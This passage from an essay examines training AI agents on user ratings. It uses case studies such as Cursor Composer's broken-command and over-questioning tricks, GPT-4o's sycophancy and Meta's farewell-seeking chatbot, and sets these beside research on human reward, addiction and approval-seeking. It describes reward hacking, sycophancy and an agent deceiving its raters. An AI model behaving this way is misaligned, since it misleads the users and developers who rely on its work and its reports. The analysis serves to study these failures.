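Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to issue a broken command, which it sometimes did on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick, but it could have developed without any planning. Suppose real attempts at a hard task succeed 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Their average reward is −0.6, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of Composer's possible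 actions must add up to 1, so broken commands become more likely even though they have never earned a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

Composer's other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward function didn't discourage it from asking too many questions. The share of responses that edited code fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

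Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulation. People who want working code object when an agent avoids the task, and developers can treat each trick as a report of a bug in the reward. The argument is a good one when users or developers can see the fault, and both of Composer's tricks left clear traces in the logs. But a program that works on simple cases and fails on rare ones may leave no trace. The student programmers in the earlier experiment approved faulty programs even though they were trying to judge them correctly. If users accept and keep such code, a five-hour cycle will quickly reinforce it.

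### Where the safeguards worked

The companies used different signals and disclosed different amounts about them.

| Product | Signal from users | Weight | Main safeguard | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 1.0 for other rewards | Helpfulness and safety rewards | Less helpful answers and needless farewells |
| Meta's characters, version 12 | Possibly thumbs and continued conversations, alongside annotators' preferences | Undisclosed | Live engagement tests, later a ceiling on win rates | Overfitting and less engagement |
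| GPT-4o | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Undisclosed | Other rewards and tests before release | Sycophancy |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Apparently the main reward | Penalty for rejected suggestions | None |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to the agent's work | Undisclosed | Frequent tests and changes to the reward | Broken commands and avoidance of edits |

The checks that worked best measured something the training didn't reward. Meta's engagement tests revealed the problem with version 12 because they recorded how much people used the product, while the reward came from models of what people would prefer. Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code and so noticed that it was asking too many questions. OpenAI's tests of user approval missed the problem because approval was also part of the reward.

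The failures also depended on the signal. Users gave hearts at the end of conversations, so Meta's chatbot said goodbye and asked fewer questions. Composer could be penalised for its edits, so it asked too many questions. These cases fit the view that reward strengthens whatever behaviour earns it. None of them requires a model whose goal is reward itself, but they don't rule one out, since the companies weren't testing for it.

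A company can learn from users' reactions without rewarding a model for producing them. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that search past conversations for users who become more upset or discouraged, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI, reports that OpenAI also uses a language model to extract corrections and complaints from the conversations of users who have agreed to let it train on them, and that this produced two to three times as much actionable feedback. In both cases, a user's reaction can lead developers to a fault, which they can check against the conversation. This approach will still miss cases where a user has been misled but is content.

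Cursor's team seems to share some of these doubts about explicit ratings. ZenML's *Reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools* summarises a discussion in which the team noted that thumbs ratings mostly represent the users who bother to give them. The team also considered signals such as whether users switch to another model or stop using the product, and reward models with access to what a user did after receiving a suggestion. An agent has less influence over the code a programmer eventually writes than over a thumbs-up, though its suggestion may have shaped that code too.

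The companies may already have much of the evidence that would settle these questions, or could easily produce it. OpenAI could retrain the April version of GPT-4o with the thumbs reward at several weights, including zero, and keep the other changes. If sycophancy rose steadily with the weight, the reward would be responsible for much of it, but if sycophancy stayed high at zero, it would have another cause.

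Meta could publish whether users came back more or less often to the chatbots it trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. The odds were 8% higher for each ten-point increase in the share of messages that got a heart. That correlation doesn't show that training a chatbot to earn hearts keeps people coming back, and Han and colleagues suspect that the farewells may harm long-term engagement.

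Results for individual users would matter even more. In the simulated-user experiments, a chatbot learned to treat 2% of users harmfully while behaving well with the rest. An average over a million prompts could easily hide the same pattern. Companies could compare how their models answered the same requests from people with different conversation histories, before and after training on reactions. Cursor could run hidden tests on code that users had accepted and kept. If users accepted more code from later versions but that code failed more tests, they would have been rewarding mistakes they couldn't see.

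## What the human pursuit of satisfaction shows

Both sides of the dispute over reward-seeking use people as evidence, because people learn partly from reward, know something about what makes them feel good, and can do far more than Cursor's models or Meta's chatbots, which choose among edits or replies. Those who expect agents to seek reward cite drug addicts, while those who doubt it cite all the people who have heard of heroin but never tried it.

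Both examples compare an agent's reward with a person's own satisfaction, and they bear on whether people pursue good feelings at the expense of everything else. But when an agent is trained on ratings, its reward is also someone else's satisfaction. In that respect, the agent is more like a person who lives for approval, and the relevant question is whether such people come to care about those they please.

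### How the brain learns from reward

On the reward-learning account, the brain learns from *prediction error*, the difference between how well things are going and how well it expected them to go:

prediction error = reward now + γ × value expected from here on − value expected a moment ago.

Suppose someone finds a café whose cake is worth 10 to them. They expected nothing, so the prediction error is +10, and they learn to associate the café with cake. After enough visits they fully expect the cake, and the error is zero. If the café then runs out, the error is −10. Schultz, Dayan and Montague described this pattern in monkeys in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). Cells that release dopamine fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead, and they paused if no juice followed.

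People can want something more without liking it more. Although dopamine is often called the brain's pleasure chemical, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that causes surges of it, doesn't make ordinary people rate their feelings as more pleasant. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge predicts how much they want more of the drug but is a poor predictor of how much they like it. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, addicts' wanting grows while their liking may not change at all, and there is little evidence that liking usually declines.

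"Satisfaction" could mean the signal that trains the brain, the pull towards doing something again (wanting), or the pleasure of doing it (liking). Users who give a rating out of five are reporting something close to liking. Return visits and long conversations may be closer to wanting, so a company that trains on them could make a product harder to stop using without making it more enjoyable.

### Rats and patients who could stimulate their own brains

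The psychologist James Olds came across brain stimulation reward while watching a rat with an electrode in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he used a hand-held button to give the rat quarter-second bursts of current, and it kept returning to where it had received the last one. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats trigger the current themselves by pressing a lever. The pulse was their only reward, yet they pressed at rates comparable to those for natural rewards, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Some of Olds's later rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Animals will also neglect their bodily needs for such stimulation, according to a McGill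 University lecture abstract (2018).

The rats that kept pressing a lever wired to an electrode in their brains are weaker evidence for reward-seeking than they seem. A rat doesn't know the electrode is there, and it need not be planning to get reward. Each pulse reinforced the lever press just before it, so the view that reward forms habits predicts the same behaviour.

Portenoy and colleagues, in *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986), described a woman with an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain, which she found could also produce erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Her tampering is much closer to what Cohen and Byrnes predict, because she understood the device and worked out how to get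 more of the reward. But she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, before demanding it back, so she still cared about other things.

Patients sometimes pressed the button for reasons other than pleasure. Robert Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes a man who said he pressed it so often, at times frantically, because he felt close to an orgasm that never came. He called the feeling good, but his pressing is better explained by wanting than by contentment.

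Stimulation can also increase a desire for something other than stimulation. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* cites binge eating as a possible side effect of stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a brain region, to treat Parkinson's disease. These patients wanted food, so acting directly on the brain's reward system doesn't guarantee that a person will come to want the reward itself.

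### Why most people don't live for reward

Many people who try an addictive drug don't become addicted to it. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a large American survey that about 21% of people who use cocaine become dependent on it at some point, compared with 23% for alcohol and 68% for nicotine. Byrnes expects a few presses of a reward button to be enough to make an agent want more, although a few doses of a drug often don't have that effect on people.

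The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a purer test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His imaginary *experience machine* would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank believing they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person as well as have the experiences.

People usually refuse to enter the experience machine, but their reasons are less clear. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave.

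| What the students were told about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They are in a high-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing specific | 46% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all, most should have chosen to leave the machine, even for prison, and if they cared only about pleasant experiences, few should have chosen to leave without knowing what awaited them. People who refuse to enter the machine seem to do so partly because they are reluctant to give up the life they have. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that people also object to the machine itself, since they were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to be plugged into a tank. All of these are answers to hypothetical questions, so people who say they would refuse have not had to turn down a real offer.

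Tomasik (2014) explains the refusal by what people value. In a simple version, a parent's goals might be

1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness.

The machine would maximise the first term and make the parent believe that the children were happy too. But the parent decides before entering, while their beliefs are still accurate, and can see that the real children would lose a parent. Once inside, the parent would have no complaint. The same problem arises when a user is asked for approval only after an assistant has changed the user.

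Byrnes puts more weight on how people learn their values. Hearing about a drug isn't enough to make someone crave it, as with the button in *Reward button alignment*. People judge plans by what they have learned to value, so someone can know that heroin would feel wonderful and still find the idea unappealing, because they haven't yet learned from experience to want it.

Byrnes describes the mechanism in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* as a planner with a "little demon" in its head. The planner pursues its current desires. After each reward, the demon edits those desires to reduce the prediction error, usually by making whatever the planner was thinking about more attractive. The planner might come to desire reward itself, but it can also desire many other things, such as food and friends. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has a weak desire for reward that they weigh against other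 desires, and almost nobody has one that overrides everything else.

Part of the reason is that the first thing to predict a reward tends to keep the credit for it. A child learns that sweets are pleasant. Years later they learn about the brain signals behind the pleasure, but don't start to crave those signals, because sweets already predict the reward and leave little prediction error to correct. Suppose, for illustration, that sweets predict 0.95 of a reward of 1, and that each error changes a desire by a tenth of the error. Desire for the brain signals could then grow by at most 0.005 per sweet. One dose of a drug that delivered a reward of 10 to someone who expected 1 would add 0.9 to a desire. Existing desires therefore protect people well against ordinary rewards, but much less well against enormous ones.

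Alex Turner explains the same facts differently. He thinks people come to care about things like dogs because reward strengthened their thoughts about dogs, and that a person with such values can foresee that heroin would make them care less about dogs, so they refuse it to protect what they value. Byrnes thinks people refuse a drug they haven't tried mainly because it doesn't appeal to them. Turner's explanation requires more foresight, but the person could still have a reason to refuse after a first dose, which fits the many people who try a drug and stop.

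Turner thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza and feel no pleasure, unless they were hungry enough to need the food. By the test he applies to agents, that is choosing the reward over the task, so this concession counts against him. He also regards people as the strongest remaining evidence that agents can come to value reward, since some people value it strongly and many value it a little.

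### Why satisfaction fades

A person who lived for satisfaction would find it hard to keep. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) treats reward as pleasure and defines happiness as prediction error. It splits happiness into the *payout*, how far the latest reward beats expectations, and *good news*, how far the outlook has improved. In its example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just before the pilot announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

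An agent that knows its world perfectly therefore has an expected happiness of zero, however much reward it gets. The value it expects now is, by definition, the average of the next reward plus γ times the value it will expect afterwards. The difference between the two averages zero, so only good luck can make the agent happy, and bad luck offsets it on average. Daswani and Leike connect this to the *hedonic treadmill*, the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after events like winning a lottery or being injured in an accident.

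Their direct evidence is inconclusive. They used data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and reported how happy they felt. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, compared with 0.59 for the sum of the rewards. The game couldn't separate the two ideas because its expected rewards were close to zero.

Fading satisfaction may nevertheless be useful. In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022), Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan simulated agents whose reward combined the task's own reward, how far it exceeded what the agent had expected, and how far it exceeded a level the agent aspired to. These agents were less happy than ordinary ones but learned faster and did better in a wide range of environments. Comparing rewards with an aspiration level kept them exploring, and comparing rewards with expectations helped most when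 rewards were rare or the environment changed. The agents did worse when the comparisons were too strong or when many options were similar. If people work in a similar way, a user can be dissatisfied with an assistant that is serving them well.

For a user-satisfaction reward, the consequences depend on how ratings respond to expectations. Take the extreme case, in which the rating is the quality of the service minus the quality the user expected. After each task the user's expectation moves a fraction α of the way towards what they got. Each rating then equals the change in expectation divided by α, and the ratings over any number of tasks add up to

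(final expectation − initial expectation) ÷ α.

Suppose α is 0.2 and an assistant permanently improves its service from 0.5, the level the user expects, to 0.8. The improvement earns 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 points in total. The ratings then return to zero, even if the user enjoys better flights for years. Real ratings presumably reflect quality as well as surprise, which would weaken the effect. But a developer who sees average ratings slip back can't conclude that the product has got worse, just as Cobot's falling reward didn't prove that it had stopped learning.

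Comparing two answers to the same request avoids much of this problem, because the user's expectation is the same for both and cancels out. The expectation doesn't cancel out when the assistant can change it. If the assistant warns before every search that good flights are almost impossible to find, and this lowers the user's expectation by 0.1, each rating rises by 0.1 even though the flights are no better.

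Signals that record only delight also reward uneven service. If an assistant alternates between good service at 0.8 and poor service at 0.2, with α at 0.2, the user's ratings settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. These average zero, the same as for steady service at 0.5. But if delighted users leave hearts and disappointed ones do nothing, the low ratings go unrecorded. Uneven service then earns an average of 0.17 per task, while steady service earns nothing.

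### People who live for approval

Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, are puzzled that psychologists took so long to appreciate how strongly people seek acceptance. Hughes (2018) notes earlier evidence that the brain values approval and money in a "common currency", though the situation can greatly change what approval is worth. People who want approval often flatter, but many also become considerate. Their consideration seems encouraging for training an agent on satisfaction, but Byrnes has tried to explain why it may not carry over from people to agents.

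Byrnes's late-2025 essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* proposes an innate human drive that he calls Approval Reward. Suppose you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. Your brain produces reward if she seems to feel good and the opposite if she seems to feel bad, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. The drive extends to what Zoe would think if she were there, so people take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks it may fire thousands of times a day.

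He argues that a reward button wouldn't produce the same thing. If you secretly pressed a button whenever you noticed a robot following the rules, he expects the robot would learn to want to be *noticed* following them, and would deceive you when that worked better. The human reward system, by contrast, responds to a person's thoughts as well as their visible actions. *Social drives 1*, another of his 2025 essays, illustrates this with a spider. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people would learn to close their eyes. Because the thought of a spider nearby also feels bad, closing their eyes doesn't help, so they move away. An agent whose reward depends only on visible displeasure lacks this protection and may learn to avoid finding out that its user is unhappy.

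In the same essay, Byrnes describes a separate drive, Sympathy Reward, which makes people feel good when their friends seem happy and bad when they seem to suffer. This is close to what Hibbard wanted to build into machines. Byrnes says it can lead people to relieve their own discomfort by looking away from someone who is suffering, or by persuading themselves that the person is fine. It also gives them some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend in an experience machine against their will. Byrnes thinks people mostly don't do such things because Approval Reward outweighs the temptation. If he is right, Hibbard's reluctance to drug his wife came partly from Approval Reward, which a machine rewarded only for happy voices would lack.

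The theory explains a lot of everyday behaviour, but its biological basis is speculative. Byrnes says in the discussion of *Social drives 2* that nobody has identified the groups of brain cells that he thinks determine whether someone counts as a friend or an enemy. A commenter there reports wanting very strongly to be liked but having almost no concern for other people's distress. One self-description is weak evidence, but it fits Byrnes's claim that seeking approval and caring about people are separate drives.

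Byrnes doesn't think approval is a safe reward for a powerful AI either. A commenter on the first essay described replacing the imagined people whose approval they sought with a fictional character, and then feeling proud of selfish acts that hadn't made them proud before. An AI that can edit itself could presumably do this more thoroughly. Byrnes also says that nobody knows how to program Approval Reward, and he expects agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning to lack it unless someone works out how. Chatbots behave somewhat as if they had it because they learned from human text. People disagree about whether that behaviour would last in more capable systems, and he takes no side.

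### Where people and agents differ

A person has dozens of innate drives, and hunger or loneliness will eventually interrupt almost any pleasure. Tomasik suggests that evolution favoured boredom and diminishing returns because an animal without them could exploit one source of reward until it died. An agent trained on a single rating has no such interruptions unless its designers add them. People who refuse drugs are therefore poor evidence about the agent in Byrnes's set-up, which has no other drives. They are better evidence about a language model that learned many aims from text before being trained on rewards.

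People can't set their brain's reward system to maximum without drugs or surgery. They also can't easily choose their beliefs, so knowing that praise is undeserved can spoil it. An agent's rating is stored on a computer or depends on what a user believes, and the agent may be able to change both the stored rating and the belief. People have had little practice resisting rewards that are this easy to forge.

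A person's brain learns from a drug as soon as they take it, and the craving follows. A chatbot whose policy stays fixed between releases can't become addicted in the middle of a conversation, so the comparison with addiction is a much better fit for the continuously learning agents that Silver and Sutton want. But batch training has a danger that addiction doesn't, because a trick that works in a few conversations can become a habit in every copy of the next version.

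Most people who want to be liked have to be fairly likeable, because they can't control what others think and those they deceive may find out and retaliate. Rulers who could punish critics have often settled for forced applause. Ordinary people's behaviour is therefore a better guide to an assistant that its users can correct or abandon than to one that could control the people who rate it.
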